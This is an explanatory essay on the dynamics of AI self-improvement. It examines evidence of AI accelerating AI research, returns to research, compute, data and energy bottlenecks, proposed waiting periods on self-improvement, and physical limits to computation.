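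Code quality is a bigger problem. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a very uncertain figure from METR's earlier experiment, Kwa gets a gain of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also produce code that contributes little, because writing it has become easy and fun. One reader of Kwa's post described testing product ideas much faster than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions.

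### METR's assessment of research speed

METR examined more directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks working with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It accepted no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

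Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

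Unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that AI progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same rate. Someone looking only at public models could see that pattern, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Even in their most aggressive forecast three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4 per cent.

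*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on diminishing returns, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors. The remaining public evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers.

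### Why faster progress does not prove that r is above one

In Jones's equation, extra labour speeds up progress only temporarily unless the labour keeps growing. Suppose a company's research effort has been growing at a steady rate, and AI suddenly makes it ten times as large, after which it grows at the old rate again. Efficiency grows faster for a while, but the company uses up the easier improvements sooner, and efficiency growth falls back to its old rate. Efficiency ends up 10^r times as high as it would have been, which is about 5 times if r is 0.7 and about 16 times if r is 1.2.

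Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much labour AI must be supplying. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so doubling the overall pace through software alone would require software to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10-fold because researchers have already used up easy improvements during months of faster progress. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the increase at about 12-fold.

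This is far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding. The two estimates also treat diminishing returns differently. Kwa cites a formula in which a 3.5-fold increase in labour doubles the pace of research, with no allowance for easy improvements running out. The amount of labour that AI appears to have added therefore depends on an assumption about how quickly research gets harder, which is what r is supposed to measure.

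Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with r being above or below one. While AI is still taking over research tasks from people, each new model can add a lot of labour, so progress can speed up even if r is 0.7. Once AI does nearly all the research, that source of extra labour runs out, and progress would keep accelerating only if r were above one. Davidson and Houlden model these two effects separately. They estimate that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether progress in their model accelerates or slows.

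A better test would compare progress between periods with similar staff and computing but different AI capability. No company has published such a comparison, and none is likely to hold its computing constant for one. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to release the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. These figures would narrow the range for r considerably.

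### Why r could fall as the ceiling approaches

Even if we measured r exactly today, we would not know where growth will stop. Jones's equation treats a and b as constants, but software cannot become infinitely efficient. As it approaches its limit, improvements must become harder to find, until no amount of research can double its efficiency again and r is zero.

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the available doublings. Progress is fastest at that point, and each later doubling takes longer than the last. If r starts at 2, progress keeps accelerating until half of the doublings are done.

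This model takes the distance to the ceiling as an input. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could grow between a million-fold and 10^16-fold after AI takes over the research. Combined with their other estimates, this gives about a 60 per cent chance that one year would bring at least three years of progress at recent rates, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would bring at least ten.

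The early doublings would provide very little evidence about which ceiling was right. Suppose that r starts at 1.2, a is one, and the first doubling takes 30 days. The second doubling takes 26.7 days whether the ceiling is 20 or 50 doublings away. The third takes 24.5 days with the lower ceiling and 24.1 with the higher one. The ceilings differ by a factor of about a billion, but after almost three months the two processes are less than half a day apart.

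The decline in r might not be steady either. A new approach to AI could raise r again by making more easy improvements available, as some of the successive S-curves in computing did. Or r could stay high until the last few doublings and then collapse, like the growth of bacteria about to run out of food.

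## Bottlenecks in chips, experiments, data and time

Even if research ideas never got harder to find, self-improvement would still need chips for experiments, data to learn from, and time for training runs to finish. A shortage of any of these could stop progress at a certain level or only slow it down. Most of the proposed bottlenecks seem more likely to slow progress than to stop it.

### Amdahl's law

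In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. Researchers spend 30 of them waiting for a training run that nobody can shorten, and the other 70 designing experiments, writing code and analysing results. If AI does that work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 37 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the cycle takes 30 days, so research can be at most 3.3 times as fast.

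In general:

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the cycle that stays at its old speed, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes.

Amdahl's law may help to explain why Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as before while its models improve only about 1.9 times as fast. Those figures would fit if 46 per cent of the work had not sped up. Even instant coding would then make the models improve only 2.2 times as fast as before. This is a rough illustration, because producing eight times as much code does not necessarily mean that coding is eight times as fast.

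Amdahl's law limits the pace of research but sets no ceiling on total progress. At 3.3 times the old pace, ten years of progress takes about three years, and progress continues after that.

The share of research that AI cannot speed up may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. If people had to do 30 per cent of the tasks, and work on one task could never make up for a shortage on another, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by 3.3, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly make up for each other, which raises the limit to about 22 times. Under the same assumption, the limit would be about 370 times if people had to do only 10 per cent.

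Progress in this model can therefore keep accelerating even if AI never takes over every task. This requires each doubling of the total research done so far to more than double both this limit and the labour that AI supplies. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the limit and 1.07 for the labour, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. Human-only tasks therefore look less likely to stop the acceleration than a shortage of AI labour caused by slow gains in efficiency. But the estimate for the limit relies on METR's time horizons, which are weak evidence about work that a computer cannot check. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

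### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

Experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took up 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took up 10 per cent. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might also choose experiments well enough to need fewer.

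Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they don't change the mix, σ is zero, and extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

A standard formula for research effort, F, is:

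F = (wK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power, L is research labour, and w is the weight on computing. If σ is below one, F has a maximum for any fixed K, however large L becomes. The table shows that maximum when w is one half and K and L both start at 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
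| 0.83 | About 30 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 0.95 | About 520,000 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, gives about 30 as an example. A small error in σ can therefore make a tight limit irrelevant.

The formula may also not hold this far from present conditions. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights would imply that no amount of extra talent could speed up research more than about 30-fold, which is hard to believe.

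Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from hiring and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they compared labour with raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so the two were good substitutes. But they got the opposite result when they compared labour with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. In that case σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

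The answers differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so quickly that near-full-size experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing per researcher, which looks like substituting computing for labor if raw computing is what matters. But they also kept paying for large experiments as the price rose, which suggests that researchers could not do without them, if those experiments are what matter.

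The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI implies that it used nine times as much for research as for training in 2024. If the true ratio differed from the assumed one but stayed constant, the error would matter little, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

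Even if σ is well below one, efficiency would keep improving on fixed chips. Research effort would reach its maximum and the rate of improvement would decline, as it would with a human team of fixed size. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as they accumulated, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and Eth and Davidson at Forethought argue that this could let progress accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. The savings help only if small experiments remain informative. If each experiment has to be as large as the latest model's training run, the same chips can run no more of them than before.

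The history of AI research offers evidence for both views. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Henry Josephson reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and validate. A reply to the paper points out that researchers discovered three of the largest improvements, including the transformer, in experiments that would take about an hour on one modern chip, roughly a ten-millionth of the computing used to train a leading model. The disagreement is partly about whether the small experiments could have shown how well the ideas would work at full size.

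A fixed stock of chips could also set a real ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further doesn't increase capability until T grows. The example reflects evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more and more chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find algorithms that suit that supply.

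### Software, chip design and chip factories

The supply of chips will not stay fixed for long, and AI could help to increase it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
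| Chip technology | The design of chips and the methods for making them | Months to adapt factories, and many more to produce new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build and run factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

The probabilities are rough guesses that ignore regulation and war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build more robots and factories face weaker diminishing returns. Twice as many robots can build about twice as much if they have enough raw materials.

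These delays are generation times, so they limit the speed of each loop. They also allow growth to stop and start again. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down, until more and better chips set off further growth. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme example, doubling the computing power would raise the ceiling on capability fourfold. A chart that ended during the pause would show a convincing S-curve, as would a chart of bacteria that had used up their glucose but not yet begun to grow on lactose.

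The pause could be short, because companies already spend AI revenue on more chips without help from robots. It could also last for years if investors lost confidence or electricity ran short. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Data and checking

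Some progress in algorithms may really be progress in data. Beren Millidge, a researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most of it is. Some of these gains, such as those from filtering junk out of training text, can happen only once. Other kinds of data, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning, are easier to keep producing, and AI could help design them. Another analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues concludes that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data need not become a bottleneck.

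Practice tasks are useful only if something can tell a good answer from a bad one. A computer can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, but judging a new model design may take an expensive training run, and judging whether a research question was worth asking may take years.

AI may therefore speed up some parts of its own development much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show what happens if the computing costs of two necessary parts add up:

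1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, and A is the efficiency of the whole. If both parts need the same resources at first and AI cuts what one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, producing a temporary "growth spurt".

The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, but here it limits the level of efficiency rather than the speed of research. This limit holds only if nobody can improve the other part. If people keep improving it at the old pace, overall progress falls back to about that pace. Some parts have hard limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast.

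Progress could also be uneven because some work is harder to check. AI might accelerate at mathematics, programming and making training cheaper, but improve slowly at work that needs judgement. Success at the checkable tasks might still help with the rest if it led to a method that let models learn from far fewer examples.

### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, argued in March 2026 that small losses at many points would prevent an intelligence explosion. He identifies three assumptions behind the usual case for one: AI can keep building its successors, each successor brings a larger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research but thinks friction will undermine all three.

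One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single score, but a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which is much harder to automate than testing each idea separately.

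Small losses can matter a lot because they multiply. Suppose that without losses, each round of improvement would make the next round's gain 1.5 times as large. If five steps in the cycle each waste 10 per cent of the benefit, only 59 per cent remains, and each gain is 0.89 times the last. The gains then shrink towards zero, and total progress levels off at about nine times the first gain. With slightly smaller losses, each gain would equal the last, and progress would be linear, with no ceiling.

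Lambert expects roughly linear progress, so his argument is mainly about speed. METR later found acceleration at Anthropic, which is evidence against a constant pace. It is weaker evidence against his account of friction, because the acceleration came mostly from tasks with clear answers, where he would expect AI to help most.

### Waiting periods

People could also slow the loop on purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

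If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. The rule is a form of damping, because it slows the loop more as the loop speeds up. A 75-day wait adds about a fifth to a generation that takes a year, but it makes a 15-day generation six times as long. The rule sets no ceiling, because it does not limit how much better each generation can be. Developers might also avoid it by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

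Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the wait. If it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait.

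Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that it would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. The company has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Using his model, Lifland calculates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

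Critics want much stronger limits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, then seeking an international agreement to slow down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he thinks governments should be able to block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. That power could cap AI capabilities, but only while governments enforced the cap and developers elsewhere did not exceed it.

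## How much room physics and engineering leave

If nobody stopped self-improvement on purpose, it would eventually reach a limit set by physics or engineering. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord lists six ceilings it might meet, which run roughly from the highest to the lowest:

1. the limits of intelligence itself
2. the matter and energy available
3. the best that the present kind of chip can do
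4. the best that the present kind of algorithm can do
5. gaps in the training data
6. flaws in the AI system that starts the process

Physics puts firm limits on how much computation a given amount of energy can support. Engineers can estimate how far present chips could improve, but estimates for algorithms are mostly guesswork. Ord gives no figures for the other limits.

Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game if its opponent started far enough ahead, and could not forecast chaotic systems far into the future. These limits hold in principle, but there is no agreed unit for measuring them, so nobody can say how many doublings away they are.

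### What a joule or a kilogram could compute

Some technologies have already reached a physical limit. Messages have crossed the Earth at close to the speed of light for many decades, according to a comment on *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, so they can't get much faster. Computing is much further from its limits.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

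E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested this minimum with a one-bit memory, a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two positions. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released fell and then levelled off at Landauer's minimum.

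NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so each operation uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But an operation erases more than one bit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, point out that an operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, which loses 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 10 bits per operation, a joule could power at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so chips could become about 3 million times as efficient, which is between 21 and 22 doublings.

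The headroom depends on how much erasing is necessary. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) counts only 12 erased bits for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces, and finds a gap of about 10¹⁹. The true headroom would be that large only if a computer could do all the arithmetic behind a token without erasing anything else.

In principle, a computer could use less energy than Landauer's limit. The limit applies only to operations that lose information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without them. Engineers have built "reversible" circuits that work this way and waste less energy. But correcting errors still means erasing bits, and faster computation uses more energy, as *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains. Ordinary computers therefore can't get below Landauer's limit, but reversible ones might,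 by an unknown amount.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that a one-kilogram computer using all the energy in its mass (E = mc²) could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁵ times as many as an H100 performs.

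This limit doesn't show what anyone could build. The computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of a thousand to a billion, depending on how much of the work the computer does in parallel.

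Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Any realistic computer would overheat long before it approached the quantum speed limit.

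### How much energy there is

AI could also use more energy. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They guessed that this share could grow 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would multiply that by roughly another billion.

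The factor of 3,000 is closer to a theoretical maximum than to a plan. People use about 20 terawatts of energy in total, and 3,000 times that is about half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Even if the figure refers only to electricity, ordinary solar panels would have to cover roughly half the planet.

Heat is another constraint, because almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) examines this problem. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but energy from other sources would add heat. An extra 60,000 terawatts would raise the heat the Earth has to shed from about 239 watts per square metre to more than 350, well past the threshold for a runaway greenhouse. Computers that ran on most of the Sun's output would therefore have to be in space.

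AI could use up the first part of this room quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Leading chips have become about 40 per cent more efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). New chips therefore need roughly 1.8 times as much electrical power each year, which would amount to a 100-fold increase in about eight years.

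The galaxy has about 200 billion other stars, but Ord notes that expanding to them would be slow. Even at the speed of light, the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, which eventually falls behind any exponential growth.

### The present kind of chip

Unless their basic design changes, chips will probably stop becoming more energy-efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient today's chip design could become. Most of the energy these chips must use goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and even a simple operation on 4-bit numbers switches about 30 transistors. The wires may be harder to improve, because the charge they hold per centimetre at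 a given voltage has barely changed since 2007.

One study's central estimate was that chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. A 207-fold gain would take between seven and eight doublings. At the historical pace of one every two years, chips would get there about 15 years after the H100, in the late 2030s.

NVIDIA says in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that its GB300 system delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of the H100 generation. That would already be more than half of those doublings. But the comparison covers whole systems running particular AI models, so software and networking, rather than more efficient arithmetic, may account for much of the gain.

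Ho and colleagues leave out reversible circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. Any of these could start a new S-curve, as multi-core processors did when clock speeds stalled.

### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains.

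It is much less clear how much computing a brain does. Neurons do not perform arithmetic on binary numbers, so researchers have to guess how many operations a signal between two neurons is worth. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a figure of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning, which is about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. An H100 can perform about as many, but it uses 700 watts, which would make the brain nearly 40 times as efficient. If the brain does 100 times less computing than this, the H100 is already more efficient. If it does 100 times more, the brain is nearly 4,000 times as efficient, which is well beyond the central estimate for the present kind of chip.

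The gap in learning is larger. A brain uses about 5 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over all AI research would need 10²⁸ operations to train, 10,000 times as many as a person uses to learn. On H100s running at full speed, that would take about 2 terawatt-hours, nearly 400,000 times as much energy as the brain uses. Chips account for a factor of nearly 40 in that gap, and algorithms and data account for the remaining factor of 10,000.

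### How much better software could get

Forethought's estimates for software all start from this comparison. Davidson and colleagues assumed a training run of 10²⁹ operations, which is five factors of ten less efficient than a person. They added another 4 to 12 factors of ten for improvements on human learning and took the midpoint of the total, about 13. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 12 in its detailed calculation. Davidson and Houlden later allowed 2 to 6 factors of ten for catching up with human learning and 4 to 10 for going beyond it, or 6 to 16 in all.

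They built up the second part from a list of possible advantages over human learning:

| Advantage | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a network the size of a brain | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3- to 10-fold |
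| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
| Direct communication between copies | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains give 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some of them might overlap.

Only the first row rests on a detailed calculation. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years, about one a second. Language models use computing power most efficiently when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter, their closest equivalent to a synapse. If the same rule applied to brains, a network trained on more data per parameter could match a brain's performance with about 1/30,000 of the computation. But the rule comes from networks with a very different design, and Davidson and Houlden accept that it might not apply to brains. The other rows are guesses. The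 largest measured improvement in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about 100-fold, over three years.

The estimates for each resource therefore have very different foundations:

| Resource | Room left | Doublings | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10⁶- to 10¹⁶-fold | 20–53 | A rough comparison with the brain, then mostly guesses |
| Chips of the present kind | About 200-fold | 7–8 | An engineering estimate that extrapolates from current designs |
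| Chips at Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold | 21–22 | Established physics, plus a guess of 10 erased bits per operation |
| Energy on Earth | 300,000-fold | 18 | The supply of sunlight, plus a guess at AI's share |
| All the Sun's light | A further billion-fold | 30 | The Sun's known output, whether or not anyone could capture it |

Davidson and colleagues add up their figures in effective compute, which treats doubling the efficiency of software as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Using energy captured on Earth, the total is about 24 factors of ten, or 80 doublings, which is about as many doublings as in the Hiroshima bomb's chain reaction.

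The most reliable figures are for the limits that AI would take longest to reach. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could come first, but its limit is the least certain.

### If there is much less room

The middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for software is 11 factors of ten, or about 37 doublings of training efficiency. They count each factor of ten as a year of AI progress at the recent pace. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

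Rerunning their equations with a nearer ceiling shows how much the results depend on the ceiling's distance. The table gives the number of years of progress, at the recent pace, that would be made in the first year after AI takes over all the research. It assumes a fixed supply of chips and an initial eightfold speed-up in software research. The returns to research, r, start at either 1.2, their median estimate, or 2.4.

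| Room left in software | Progress in the first year (r = 1.2) | Progress in the first year (r = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 factors of ten | 4.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 6 factors of ten | 3.4 years | 5.8 years |
| 3 factors of ten | 2.4 years | 3 years |
| 1 factor of ten | 1 year | 1 year |

The model measures software by how many equally useful AI workers the same chips could run. By that measure, software has recently doubled eight times a year.

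If r starts at 1.2, lowering the ceiling from 11 factors of ten to 3 makes it 100 million times lower but reduces the first year's progress by less than half. Progress starts to slow early, so most of the room under the higher ceiling is still unused when the year ends. If r starts at 2.4, progress accelerates for much longer and the ceiling matters far more. With only one factor of ten available, the explosion ends within about four months for either starting value of r.

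### Gaps in the data and flaws in the starting system

More computing power cannot supply information that nobody has recorded. Ord points out that training data leaves out much, especially skills people can't put into words and knowledge that depends on context. He adds that hard-to-check tasks could limit AI even if its effective compute were unlimited. AI systems could collect some of the missing data themselves, but they would often have to wait for events in the physical world.

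Self-improvement could also stall because of flaws in the system that started it. For example, an AI that cannot tell when a line of research has failed might never find a way to fix that flaw.

This kind of stall could happen well below all the other limits, depending on where the process started. Two companies with the same chips and power supply could stall at very different capabilities because they began with different models.

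## Whether the levelling-off would come only far beyond human understanding

Good thought that self-improvement would leave human intelligence far behind, and some people conclude that it would level off only where humans could no longer follow. That conclusion depends on four claims, all of which have to be true:

1. Nothing puts the ceiling near human ability.
2. More computing power and better algorithms still buy useful capability well past that point.
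3. Self-improvement gets that far before something else stops it.
4. The result would be incomprehensible to people, and not merely better than they are.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful philosophical version of the argument. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His main assumption, the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point.

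It is unclear whether a hundredfold gain on some scale would amount to the gap between a person and a mouse. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so he requires a scale that roughly matches our intuitions about who is cleverer than whom.

### Whether the ceiling lies near human ability

One argument for a ceiling near human ability is that language models learn mostly from what people have written, and they have already used much of the best of it. Going beyond human knowledge takes experiments, which are slow, and a simulation can only teach what its designers knew when they built it. On this view, AI will level off at about the ability of a very clever person who has read everything.

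Nobody has read everything, so even this ceiling is above any human. The argument is also weaker where AI can learn without human examples. Chess programs overtook the world champion in the 1990s, and their ratings kept rising at about the same pace. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Within three days it could win 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

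In other fields, machines slowed down once they caught up with people, because the tasks were easy enough for people to do almost perfectly. People make very few mistakes when reading handwritten digits, so programs that matched them had almost no room left to improve. Marion Tinsley, the best human draughts player, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years, so machines had little room to do better.

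Progress can also slow near the human level when people have to provide the examples or mark the answers. This may partly explain why the models METR tested in November did much worse at designing evaluations than at tasks a computer can check. It isn't necessarily a firm limit, since people can often recognise better work than they could produce.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that there is no known reason for intelligence to become much harder to improve just after the human level. Chalmers agrees that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman suggests a possible reason in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). If a rocket has to start out 15 times as heavy as it ends up to reach a certain speed, it has to start out 225 times as heavy to reach twice that speed. Newman thinks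 it conceivable that intelligence has a similar problem, because a smarter system has to keep track of more facts and subtler connections. But nobody has shown that it does, or that improvement would become prohibitively difficult near the human level.

Human evolution offers some evidence that intelligence does not get steeply harder to improve. Yudkowsky points out that later improvements in our ancestors' intelligence do not seem to have taken ten times as long as earlier ones. He also argues that extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had been worth little, mutations that let a brain do the same thinking with less energy would have led to smaller brains. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

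This does not show how far the gains continue. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of extra thinking may have levelled off in recent evolution. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees could also come from language, which let knowledge build up over generations but which a species can acquire only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans are unlikely to have made every such one-time gain already, since we still cannot rewrite our own mental software or expand onto new hardware. AI systems may be able to do both, but it is unclear how much each ability would help.

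There is no good reason to expect a general ceiling near human ability, although some tasks do have one. But this doesn't show that the general ceiling is far away.

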